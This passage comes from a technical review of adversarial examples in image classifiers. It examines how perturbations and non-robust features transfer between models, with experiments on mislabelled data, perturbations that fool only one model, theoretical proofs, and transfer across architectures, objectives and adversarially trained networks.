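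At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting an example as transferring only if the receiving model predicted the target label. They found the same relationship. This makes it less likely that the relationship arises because some architectures are unstable and give a wrong answer after almost any disturbance, since instability alone would rarely produce the target label. The result does not rule out the possibility that some architectures learn more easily in general.

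Using several source models would help separate the explanations. When the perturbations come from a different kind of network, the ranking of the five architectures should change if similarity to the source matters, but stay much the same if ease of learning matters.

The comparison is also limited as a guide to which signals are portable, because it changes the receiving model but keeps the signal fixed, and predicting portability requires changing the signal too. Engstrom and colleagues report one case in which the signal changes. Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed not to transfer, taught new models almost nothing about the real classes, and they fall on the same trendline as the five architectures.

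### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the perturbations are not needed. He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it classified 62.5% of the training images correctly. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of test images correctly.

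Wallace regards this as model distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. (Dataset distillation, which produces distilled images, is a different technique.) The wrong labels are a trained model's outputs, so they contain information about that model. On this view, the mislabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of model distillation. Their attack causes the original model to make mistakes, and a new model that learns to reproduce enough of a good model's mistakes will also reproduce many of its correct answers.

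In a second experiment, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label the Fashion-MNIST training images, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing images with these labels classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly. When he rescaled the clothing images to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

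He also gave a tiny example. He placed 32 points at random in a square, randomly gave each one of two labels, and trained a small network until it got all 32 right. Then he made adversarial examples and trained a new network on them, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The new network gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. Random guessing would do at least this well about once in 100 attempts, so the result is suggestive, though small. Since the original labels were random, the new network could only have recovered what the first one had memorised.

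These experiments weaken the argument that a student trained on a mislabelled dataset must have learned from a pattern in the perturbation if it is accurate on real images. Accuracy alone does not show this, because the student might have inferred the source model's behaviour from examples of it, and an accurate source would make the student accurate too. The two explanations predict much the same result on real test images.

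### Copying weights and copying features

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues ask what such a student copies from the source. The training data might push the student's weights towards the source's. This cannot explain transfer between architectures, because their weights do not correspond to one another, and Ilyas and colleagues' students learned in several architectures. The remaining possibility is that the student copies features, which means it comes to respond to the same patterns in images as the source, though it may detect them differently. Engstrom and colleagues say that this is the same as their own hypothesis.

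They explain Wallace's first result in the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field as "frog". A new model trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true of real photographs. They add that ordinary training is similar because it distils features from the people who labelled the images.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows feature copying more directly. They took a labeled image and adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the source model's second-to-last layer responded to both in the same way, then gave the adjusted image the first image's true label. They made one set of images with an ordinary source and another with an adversarially trained one. A student trained normally on the second set classified 85.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It also classified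 48.2% correctly under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.25, compared with 4.49% for a network trained on the original photographs. The student had therefore acquired some of the source's robustness as well as its accuracy. The researchers report the same results when the student and source had different architectures.

The argument against weight copying is convincing for these experiments, but it depends on the student and source having different architectures. It does not apply when the student starts from the same weights as its source, as can happen in subliminal learning, because the two models' weights then correspond and copying remains possible.

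Engstrom and colleagues also deny that matching a source's answers is always enough to recover the source. A linear classifier has so few parameters that about one more labelled point than it has input dimensions can determine it. A large neural network can fit arbitrary labels on more images than its training set contains, so it can agree with the source on those images and still disagree elsewhere. They cite a failed attempt to reconstruct an 18-layer network from its answers to random noise. Nakkiran's perturbations are another counterexample, because their labels match the source's answers but students trained on them still fail to learn the real task.

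Wallace's digits experiment shows that the inputs can still be very different from the task's own data. Images of clothes have edges, strokes and corners that a digit classifier responds to, and pure noise may have too few of these. So what a student can recover from a source seems to depend on whether the inputs activate the relevant features and whether those features are the easiest way for the student to fit the labels.

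Calling the process feature distillation does not fully settle the dispute, however. Distillation explains only why a student comes to resemble the source after training on its answers, while the shared-feature explanation also covers models that have had no contact with the source. Success in the mislabelled-data experiment is therefore evidence that the source's brittle features are useful and that other models can learn them, but not that other models would have learned them on their own. Prediction transfer still tests that more directly.

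The 32-point example is also in tension with the reply's claim that this kind of distillation would fail unless the adversarial examples changed features that are good for classification. The example's labels are random, so there are no such features to find, although the test used points the source had memorised, not new ones. A student's errors on real images could help distinguish between the explanations. If the student has copied the source, the two should share more errors than the source shares with an independent model of equal accuracy.

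### Theories of learning from perturbations

The two proofs by Kumano and colleagues, for nearly orthogonal images and for wide networks, both concern networks with one hidden layer and two classes labelled +1 and −1. In the first, the sign of the following score gives the student's answer for a test image z:

score(z) = Σ μ_n t_n ⟨x_n, z⟩ / Σ μ_n + ε · S(z) / ‖Σ λ_k y_k x_k‖

The first part is what the student learns from the original images and their new labels t_n. The term ⟨x_n, z⟩ measures how similar two images are by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the results, and the μ_n are positive weights. The second part comes from the perturbations. S(z) is the source model's score, and everything else in the second part is positive, so the sign of that part matches the source's answer. A larger ε gives the source's answer more influence.

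Random labels make the first part mostly cancel out. The two-class version of the permuted dataset reverses every label, so the first part pulls towards the opposite of the source's answer. As the dataset grows, the two parts can grow at the same rate, so more images do not guarantee success. To explain learning from reversed labels, Kumano and colleagues also assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. Their first theory is therefore weaker for the stricter of the two experiments, and has to assume part of what that experiment was meant to show.

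Kumano and colleagues relaxed most of the other assumptions in their later proof for wide networks.

| | Nearly orthogonal images | Wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Almost no pattern in common | Any |
| Attack | Computed from the exact decision boundary | One ordinary gradient step |
| Perturbation size | Very small for large datasets | Any |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any |
| Hidden units | Any number | A very large number |

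The first proof applies only to very small perturbations. The size limit is proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of pixel values in each image and N is the number of training images. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, √(d/N) is about 0.25, and the constants in the theorem reduce the limit further. Ilyas and colleagues used perturbations of size 0.5. The wide-network proof has no such restriction. Its main theorems assume random labels, but a more general version allows any labels.

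It gains this freedom by assuming what theorists call lazy training. In a very wide network, each hidden unit's weights barely move during training, so nearly all the units keep switching on and off for the same inputs as before. The network then behaves almost like a linear model built on fixed random units. Kumano and colleagues show that the perturbation for an image x_n points approximately along

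Σ y_k Φ(x_n, x_k) x_k

where the sum runs over all the training images. The factor Φ is an average over many random hidden units, and it is larger for images that are more alike. A perturbation therefore draws most heavily on the training images that resemble the one under attack.

This average also explains why the student and source need not share starting weights. Each network has its own random units, but with enough of them the averages are almost the same, much as two large random samples of voters give similar poll results. The two networks therefore weigh similarities between images in nearly the same way. The theorem assumes that both networks have the same basic design, so its support for transfer to another initialization does not extend to another architecture.

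According to the proof, more pixels always make it easier for the student to match the source. Larger perturbations, more training images and longer training also help, but none of them guarantees a match. In a test on artificial data with 1,000 training examples, the student's accuracy rose with the number of input values, as predicted.

Both proofs are about patterns in the raw training images. Deep networks combine pixels into more abstract features over many layers, and Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their wide-network analysis does not capture these features. This omission seems to matter when the perturbations are added to random noise. On CIFAR-10, students trained on perturbed noise scored about 10%, no better than guessing, although the first theory predicts that noise is an especially favourable background because it contains no visible object to mislead the student. Kumano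 and colleagues suggest that noise differs too much from photographs for the student to learn features that work on both.

The prediction held almost perfectly on artificial data. Kumano and colleagues trained the source on random inputs with 10,000 values each and random labels. They then added its perturbations to 10,000 unrelated noise images and trained a student on them from scratch. The student never saw the source's training inputs, but it labelled 99% of them correctly, compared with 50% for a student trained on the same kind of noise without perturbations. As in Wallace's 32-point example, the labels followed no rule that a model could have learned from fresh data, so the perturbations had passed on what the source had memorised.

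## Perturbations that affect only the model they were made for

An ordinary attack follows the source model's gradient, so one perturbation can mix patterns that other models use with quirks that matter only to the source. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a model classify a picture of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue background, so following the gradient may make the picture bluer. Blue is real evidence of a plane, and a new model could learn that association from the perturbed images. Nakkiran tried to make perturbations from the quirks alone.

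### Keeping ten other networks on the true class

The source model was an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from new random initializations and used them in the attack. If f is the source, f_1 to f_10 are the other networks, y is the true label and t is the target, each step replaces the image x_k with

x_(k+1) = Π[ x_k − α · ( ∇L(f, x_k, t) + mean of ∇L(f_i, x_k, y) ) ]

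The first gradient lowers the source's loss on "plane", and the second lowers the other networks' loss on "dog". If making the image bluer would move all eleven networks towards "plane", the two gradients largely cancel for that change. A change that moves only the source towards "plane" isn't cancelled, so such changes build up over the ten steps of the attack.

The table compares this method with standard projected gradient descent under the same size limits, 8/255 for L-infinity and 2.5 for L2. The new network is another ResNet-18, which was not used in the attack. The students trained on the permuted dataset, where each image's label is the class after its true one.

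| Attack | Source gives target label | New network gives target label | Student's accuracy, true labels | Student's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, with ten networks | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, with ten networks | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Prediction transfer has almost disappeared, as the 0.8% transfer rate is close to ordinary error. A network with 95% accuracy that spreads its mistakes evenly would give any particular wrong label to about 0.6% of unperturbed images. The attack still works on the source model nearly every time, so quirks must be plentiful as well as easy to find.

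Keeping ten other networks' predictions on the true class was enough to protect the new network, even though the attack never used it. That would be hard to explain if the networks' weaknesses were unrelated. It suggests that networks of this design, trained on the same images, respond to largely the same brittle patterns, and that each also has weaknesses of its own.

### A student with an easier rule to learn

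The students' scores are harder to interpret. After a standard attack, a bird labelled "cat" still looks like a bird but has the brittle patterns of a cat, and a student can fit the label by learning either. When the attack includes the ten networks, the image also keeps its brittle bird patterns, because those networks must still classify it as a bird. The second term may even strengthen these patterns. Almost everything in the image that a network would normally use then predicts the shifted label, so the student can fit the label without learning anything else.

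The 2.5% is about what such a student would score. The student gave the shifted label for 75.9% of test images, and spreading the other 24.1% evenly over the remaining nine labels would give each 2.7%. So it chose the true label no more often than it chose the other eight labels on average. After the standard attack, an even spread would have given the true label 6.6%, but the student chose it 23.7% of the time. Nakkiran's perturbations taught the student nothing about the real classes, but they might still have contained a pattern that it could have learned if the visible objects had not already predicted the labels so well.

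With random labels, students cannot learn the easier rule, because a visible bird no longer predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues tested this in 2026 with non-transferring perturbations for CIFAR-10, made by nearly the same method. Their students scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with permuted ones. With standard perturbations, the scores were 62.0% and 33.4%. Faint robust features like those Goh found in the random dataset could only have raised the 11.3%, which is already close to chance. The perturbations therefore seem to contain almost no information about the task under either labeling.

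Both experiments measured accuracy on real photographs, which would miss a student that had learned only the source's quirk, like the student in the earlier linear example that learned only a sampling error. A simple check is to hold back some of the perturbed images and test whether the student predicts their random labels. Neither Nakkiran nor Crawford and colleagues report doing this.

The training procedure may also have hidden the signal. Crawford and colleagues found that non-transferring images rarely keep their effect after the random flips, crops and other changes used in training. After these changes, the source model returned to the true label for 85.7% of them. A student trained with the same changes would rarely receive the perturbation in a form that affects even the source. Crawford and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 models this way, and probably the students as well.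 A fairer test of whether a student can learn such a quirk would leave the changes out.

There is better evidence from another direction that new networks can pick up a source model's weaknesses. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, wanted to help a company recognise stolen copies of its classifier. A thief can make such a copy by sending images to the classifier and training a new network on its answers. The researchers trained 18 copies of this kind and 18 independent networks, which learned from the true labels. They then searched for perturbations with a high value of

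T(copies) × (1 − T(independent networks))

where T is the share of networks that give the target label. They kept perturbations scoring at least 0.95, which requires something like 97% of the copies and only 2% of the independent networks. On retrained CIFAR-10 copies, the resulting test separated copies from independent networks perfectly, while an earlier method did only somewhat better than chance.

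Learning from the source's answers gave the copies weaknesses that independent training did not produce. The attack selects for these inherited weaknesses, so the result does not show how common they are. It also does not show that a student would be vulnerable to the perturbations Nakkiran made. Lukas and colleagues report that the method fails if the thief adversarially trains the copy from scratch. Still, a perturbation that does not affect independent networks can work on a network that learned from the source, so failed prediction transfer does not rule out training transfer of a quirk.

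### The original authors' reply

Engstrom and colleagues accept that these perturbations exploit bugs, meaning flaws in one classifier rather than properties of the data. They say they never ruled out bugs as a cause of adversarial examples. Their thesis requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, because models would then stay vulnerable even if the bugs were fixed.

They also see the result as support for their view, because the new dataset shows almost no transfer and almost no learning, which puts it on the trend line from the five-architecture comparison.

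This is better evidence than the original five points in one respect. Nakkiran kept the architecture fixed and changed the perturbations, so differences in how easily architectures learn can't explain why transfer and learning fell together.

The exact position of the point is less informative. The student scored below chance because it had learned the visible objects under the wrong labels, and with random labels the point would be higher. The attack also used an L2 limit of 2.5 instead of the original 0.5. One extreme case can't show that perturbations which transfer half as often teach half as much. Varying the weight given to the ten networks in the attack would produce the cases in between.

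Another part of the reply depends on the set-up. Nakkiran describes a standard attack as leaking features of the target class into the image. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a student would still rely mainly on the visible objects if the leak were small, and that their own student instead preferred the brittle patterns, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's L-infinity run with the standard attack, the student preferred the visible objects, by 40.4% to 23.7%, though brittle patterns clearly contributed in both experiments.

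### Brittleness learned from wrong labels

Nakkiran also designed a task in which a model's brittleness cannot come from a brittle pattern in the data. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (pixel values of −1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

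He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed the network's classification of almost every test image. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust. He argues that the network finds the right boundary early in training, then has to make its output change very steeply to fit the mislabelled images. Both kinds of noise are necessary, because the wrong labels create the need for these steep changes and the pixel noise makes a mislabelled white image distinguishable from other white images.

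In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove that fitting wrong labels can make any classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters of equal size, each from one class, and one label in ten is wrong. By their theorem, with about 7,600 training images, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled image. If every cluster does, a classifier that fits all its training labels gives a wrong answer somewhere within one cluster's width of every image.

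In the black-and-white task, however, the attack is much too small to reach a mislabelled image. The L2 distance between two images of the same colour is typically about 4.5, and a change of 0.01 per pixel has a length of only 0.55. So the steepness must extend well beyond the mislabelled images, as Nakkiran's explanation implies. Sanyal and colleagues also note that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised errors alone would make them.

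Weaknesses of this kind come from the training sample. A network trained on a different sample would have different mislabelled images, so there is little reason to expect the perturbations to transfer to it, although Nakkiran does not report testing this. Two networks trained on the same sample have the same errors to fit, so they might share some of the weakness. This could happen with real data, since Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effect is probably weaker there than in the invented task. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that human labellers' mistakes harmed robustness less than uniformly random errors at the same rate. Sanyal and colleagues also say that removing the wrong labels does not make a network robust.

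### How many ordinary perturbations are bugs

Nakkiran designed his perturbations to be bugs. To find out how often a standard attack produces them anyway, Crawford and colleagues calculated their ensemble score for large numbers of successful adversarial examples. The score is

JS( F(x), F(x_adv) ) / ρ

Here F is the average output of the four copies trained from other random seeds. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. Dividing by ρ, the typical distance between real images of the two classes, corrects for differences in how confident ensembles are overall.

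The table shows what share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.10, which puts them on the bug side. One network was trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly.

| L-infinity limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
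| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the smallest successful perturbations for an ordinary network but almost absent by 8/255, the usual limit in this field. Crawford and colleagues found a similar decline on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. They also estimated how large a perturbation must be to change the patterns that the ensemble uses. The average for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 0.013, or about 3/255, which is where the shares in the table begin to fall quickly. In L2 length it was 0.38, below the limit of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used, which helps explain why new networks learned so much from their perturbed images.

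The adversarially trained network had a smaller share of bugs among successful attacks than the ordinary network when the two were compared at perturbation sizes that left them with similar accuracy. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, and 36.6% of the successful attacks on it were bugs. At 1/255, the ordinary network kept 66.5% accuracy, and 64.3% of the successful attacks on it were bugs. Adversarially trained networks seem to have more bugs when compared with ordinary ones at the same perturbation size, but this is misleading because small perturbations rarely fool them. Sharpness-aware training also reduced the number of bugs, but the perturbation size needed to change shared patterns stayed at 0.013. That fits the finding that bugs lie in narrow, steep dips of the loss, which a small random change to the image is enough to leave.

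A perturbation can score above 0.10 without transferring. Suppose there are only two classes and the ensemble has 95% confidence in the correct class for typical real images. A perturbation that lowers this to 85% already scores 0.17, although the ensemble still classifies the image correctly. So the 99.8% of attacks that scored above 0.10 at 8/255 affected the other networks to some degree, which is compatible with the 52.1% targeted transfer that Nakkiran measured at the same limit. Crawford and colleagues themselves think that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuous spectrum.

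The choice of ensemble matters more than the choice of threshold. The five networks have the same architecture and training images, and differ only in their random seeds. A weakness that comes from the architecture, or from mislabelled images in the training set, would affect all five and be scored as a feature of the data. The score therefore isolates only the part of the model-specific component that depends on the seed. Training networks with several architectures on separate samples would give a stricter test.

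### Measuring the shared space

Earlier measurements of the distance between models' decision boundaries also show the effect of size. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved MNIST digits in the direction of an attack until the predicted class changed. The source network's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 away, and another network's boundary differed from it by 0.32. Their attacks used perturbations of length 5, which go far past both boundaries.

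To find out how many different directions lead to a mistake, they also started from the gradient and looked for as many perpendicular perturbations as possible that would each raise the loss enough to fool the source model. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if each direction needs a cosine of at least α, there can be at most 1/α² of them.

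| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

These are averages per digit. Random mixtures of the directions also worked. For the fully connected networks, they fooled the source network in 99% of cases and the other network in 89%, which suggests that adversarial inputs form a continuous region rather than scattered points. For the convolutional networks, which are more typical of image classifiers, the rates were 80% and 63%.

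The figure of 24.87 depends on how much larger the attack is than it needs to be, so it doesn't count the brittle features that the two networks share. Every direction the method finds leans towards the same gradient. A linear classifier, for example, has only one direction that matters, but if its boundary is 1 away and the limit is 5, each perturbation needs a cosine of only 0.2 with that direction, and the method finds 25 directions. The drop from 15.18 to 2.24 is more informative, because it shows that most of the directions that fool one convolutional network fail on another, even when a single step along the gradient transfers 68% of the time.

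### Accurate and brittle models that share nothing

Tramèr and colleagues show that two accurate, brittle models for the same task are vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples on some data but not on other data. They used linear and quadratic classifiers to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixels, and a quadratic one can also use the products of pairs of pixels. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

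For this task, they could also make adversarial examples without a source model, by moving each digit a fixed distance towards the average image of the other class. This cut the linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and the quadratic classifier's from 99.3% to 51%. They prove that every accurate quadratic classifier for these digits is vulnerable to this shift, because multiplying pixels together, as these classifiers do, largely preserves the difference between the class averages.

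Then they altered two pixels in the centre of each image. The two pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign, either positive or negative, in every 7. Neither pixel predicts the digit by itself, so the linear classifier ignores them. Their product predicts the digit perfectly, and the quadratic classifier relies on that product. Both classifiers are still accurate and brittle. Ordinary perturbations fool the linear classifier and changing the signs of the centre pixels fools the quadratic one, but neither attack works on the other model. An attacker has to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

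The product of the centre pixels is a useful, non-robust feature of the data, so this failure to transfer has a different cause from the one in Nakkiran's experiment. If someone changed the centre pixels to match random labels, a quadratic student trained on the result could learn the correct rule for real images in this dataset, but a linear student could not. Failed transfer to one receiving model therefore doesn't show that a perturbation is a quirk of the source model. The receiving model may be unable to use the feature, or may have learned another that predicts the label equally well. Tramèr and colleagues had to build their dataset by hand, and they leave open whether any real dataset has this property.

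## Which models share brittle features and which do not

Models trained on real photographs share some but not all of their brittle features, unlike the two classifiers in Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built example, which shared none. The overlap depends on how the models differ in random seed, architecture, learning objective and degree of adversarial training, and some of these differences matter much more than others.

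### Random seeds and architectures

Two networks that differ only in their random seed still have a lot in common. Standard targeted perturbations transferred between such networks more than half the time in Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 experiment. Liu and colleagues found far lower rates between networks with different architectures on ImageNet, but they also used a different attack and 100 times as many labels, so the gap between the two results is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

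Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept the source and dataset fixed and varied the receiving model. They used a ResNet-50 as the source and perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, toward incorrect labels, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. At each of 300 steps, the attack randomly resized, cropped and sometimes flipped the image before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation would not depend on exact pixel positions. With an ordinarily trained source, eight other convolutional networks gave the target label for between 15.3% and 77.9% of the images, but a vision transformer, ViT, gave it for only 3.9%. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, whereas transformers cut it into patches and learn which patches to combine.

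The architecture's family clearly matters here, but its name is a poor guide to transfer. Among the convolutional networks, ResNet50V2 had the lowest transfer rate, even though it is a revision of the source model's design, and DenseNet121 had the highest. These networks came pretrained from a software library, so their training may also differ.

For untargeted attacks, the gap between families is smaller. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked 500 images that all their models classified correctly, again using a standard ResNet-50 as the source. At 16/255, their strongest attack fooled ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, on 83.4% of the images. It fooled the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B on 67.2% and 65.0%. At 4/255, the three rates fell to 21.8%, 13.0% and 8.2%.

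Adversarial examples can transfer even better between closely related designs. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports strong untargeted transfer between small and large versions of the same standard network, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, or two sizes of ViT.

### Models that learn without labels

Changing the learning objective seems to hinder transfer more than changing the architecture. Li and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 labels with diffusion, contrastive and masked-image models, which all learn from images alone. Contrastive models learn to represent two altered versions of one photograph alike and different photographs differently. Masked-image models learn to fill in hidden patches. The researchers turned all three into classifiers by training a linear layer on top of each.

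Untargeted adversarial examples transferred well among a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network, all trained on labels. They transferred poorly between models trained on different objectives, even between a supervised and a contrastive model with the same architecture. But the three supervised networks were all convolutional, so this compares a large change of objective with a fairly modest change of architecture.

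Non-robust features also transferred poorly as training data. On CIFAR-10 images that carried only a supervised classifier's non-robust features, a contrastive model kept 43.3% of the accuracy it reaches with ordinary images, and the worst of the four objectives kept 30.7%. With the robust features of an adversarially trained classifier, the worst objective kept 79.1%. Li and colleagues then used the models that learn without labels to make non-robust images. The table gives the accuracy of new models trained on these images, compared with 10% for guessing.

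| Images made through | Trained on labels | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image model | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of images worked best for the objective it came from, although the masked-image set trained a contrastive model almost as well. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features of the images.

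This result limits the scope of premise 1, that models learn overlapping brittle features, but doesn't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, so the shared-feature account doesn't imply that brittle features are useful to every model of the same images. A model that never sees the labels has no particular reason to pick out patterns that predict them, while two classifiers can share a brittle feature as easily as one that people recognize, such as a dog's ear.

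The experiment may also understate how useful these features are without labels. Li and colleagues limited the changes that added non-robust features to an L2 length of 0.5 per photograph, but set no limit on the changes that added robust features. A change of length 0.5 accounts for roughly a thousandth of the squared variation in a CIFAR-10 image's pixel values. A model that learns by restoring pixels can ignore such a small change with almost no increase in error, and learn instead about the visible object, which is unrelated to the assigned label.

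Part of the poor prediction transfer comes from the attack's objective. When Li and colleagues computed perturbations to raise the full contrastive loss, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Perturbations that simply pushed an image's representation away from its original position cut accuracy to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss itself cut it to 0.8%. The barrier between objectives is therefore a matter of degree, as the researchers say, but a large gap remained even with the simpler representation attack.

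### A little adversarial training

CLIP's objective lies between these extremes. It learns to match images with written descriptions, which often name the object. When Springer and colleagues tested CLIP on adversarial images made on a standard ResNet-50, it gave the target label for only 0.4% of them. They then used ResNet-50s adversarially trained under different L2 limits as the source models. The table shows targeted transfer at 16/255 for three of these sources.

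| Receiving model | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
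| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Adversarial training can improve transfer even with tiny perturbations. An L2 length of 0.1, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level, whereas the attack could change each value by 16 levels. Transfer to the convolutional networks peaked when the source was trained at a length of about 0.1 and then declined, while transfer to the transformers was best with a somewhat more robust source. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source does not respond to many of the patterns that standard networks use, so attacks on it don't change those patterns.

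A targeted attack might succeed by changing many of the receiving model's features or only a few very fragile ones. To find out which, the researchers ran a second test that does not use labels.

1. Choose a target photograph and an unrelated starting photograph.
2. Perturb the starting photograph, within 16/255, until the source's second-to-last layer responds to it as it does to the target.
3. Give both images to the receiving model and compute the cosine between its own second-to-last-layer responses.

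The average cosine over 9,900 pairs rose from 0.284 to 0.497 for ResNet50V2, and from 0.066 to 0.195 for ViT, when the source network's training limit increased from 0 to 0.1. The paper concludes from this that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every network tested, although no single standard network's features do.

The claim about slightly robust networks is well supported as a comparison, since the cosine rose for all twelve receiving models, although the advantage of slightly robust sources was smaller on CIFAR-10. The absolute values are harder to interpret. CLIP had a cosine of 0.529 with the standard source, higher than most convolutional networks, even though it almost never gave the target label. Presumably CLIP's responses to any two photographs are fairly similar. The claim about standard networks goes beyond the data, because a ResNet-50 was the only source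 architecture, and another standard network might overlap with more of the others.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, offers an explanation for why resisting such small changes makes a source's perturbations so much more general. It proposes that many brittle features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an attack that alters the larger pattern will also alter its small parts, including the different parts that different standard networks may rely on.

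The strictest evidence comes from networks trained on a permuted dataset and tested on images in which only robust features are useful. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, such networks scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on images made using adversarially trained networks, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, the scores were only 11.1% to 14.3%, compared with 10% from guessing, so the evidence there is weak.

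### Robust sources and robust receivers

Awad and colleagues tested untargeted transfer with a larger set of architectures. They adversarially trained 36 networks against changes of up to 2/255 and compared them with standard versions of the same architectures. They tested transfer from four small architectures to eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and changes of up to 16/255. The table shows the receiving models' remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

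| Source | Adversarially trained receivers | Standard receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise that accuracy under transferred attacks drops from 32.9% between standard networks to 13.2% between adversarially trained ones. That comparison changes both the source and the receiver, and the adversarially trained receivers were only about 59% to 69% accurate on clean images. It is safer to compare sources on the same type of receiver. An adversarially trained source lowered accuracy by about 6 points more than a standard source did for standard receivers, and by 35 points more for adversarially trained receivers, so most of the gain in transfer is between adversarially trained models.

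Whether models had standard or robust training can affect transfer more than whether they share an architecture. Wang and colleagues used projected gradient descent at 4/255 to make perturbations on a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. Perturbations from the standard model fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images, while those from the robust model fooled the standard one on 5.6%. Transfer from a robust source was much higher at 16/255, where perturbations made with the same attack on a robust Swin-B fooled the four standard networks on 68.0% to 95.6% of images.

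Transfer between robust classifiers of four architectures averaged only 5.8% at 4/255, compared with 2.8% from the standard ResNet-50 to other standard networks. Even direct attacks on the robust classifiers succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, so Wang and colleagues divide each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the receiving model. By that measure, transfer between robust classifiers was sizeable, ranging from about 10% to 32%.

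A test with systems that answer questions about pictures gave larger ratios. The systems differed only in their image encoder, which was either CLIP or one of three robust encoders. With perturbations of up to 4/255, attacks transferred from CLIP to the robust encoders on 0% to 0.6% of images, and among the robust encoders on 6.0% to 11.8%. Even direct attacks on the robust encoders succeeded on only about 13% of images. All three are adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so shared starting weights may explain part of their overlap. Shared starting weights don't guarantee transfer, however, since attacks on CLIP itself rarely worked on the robust encoders.

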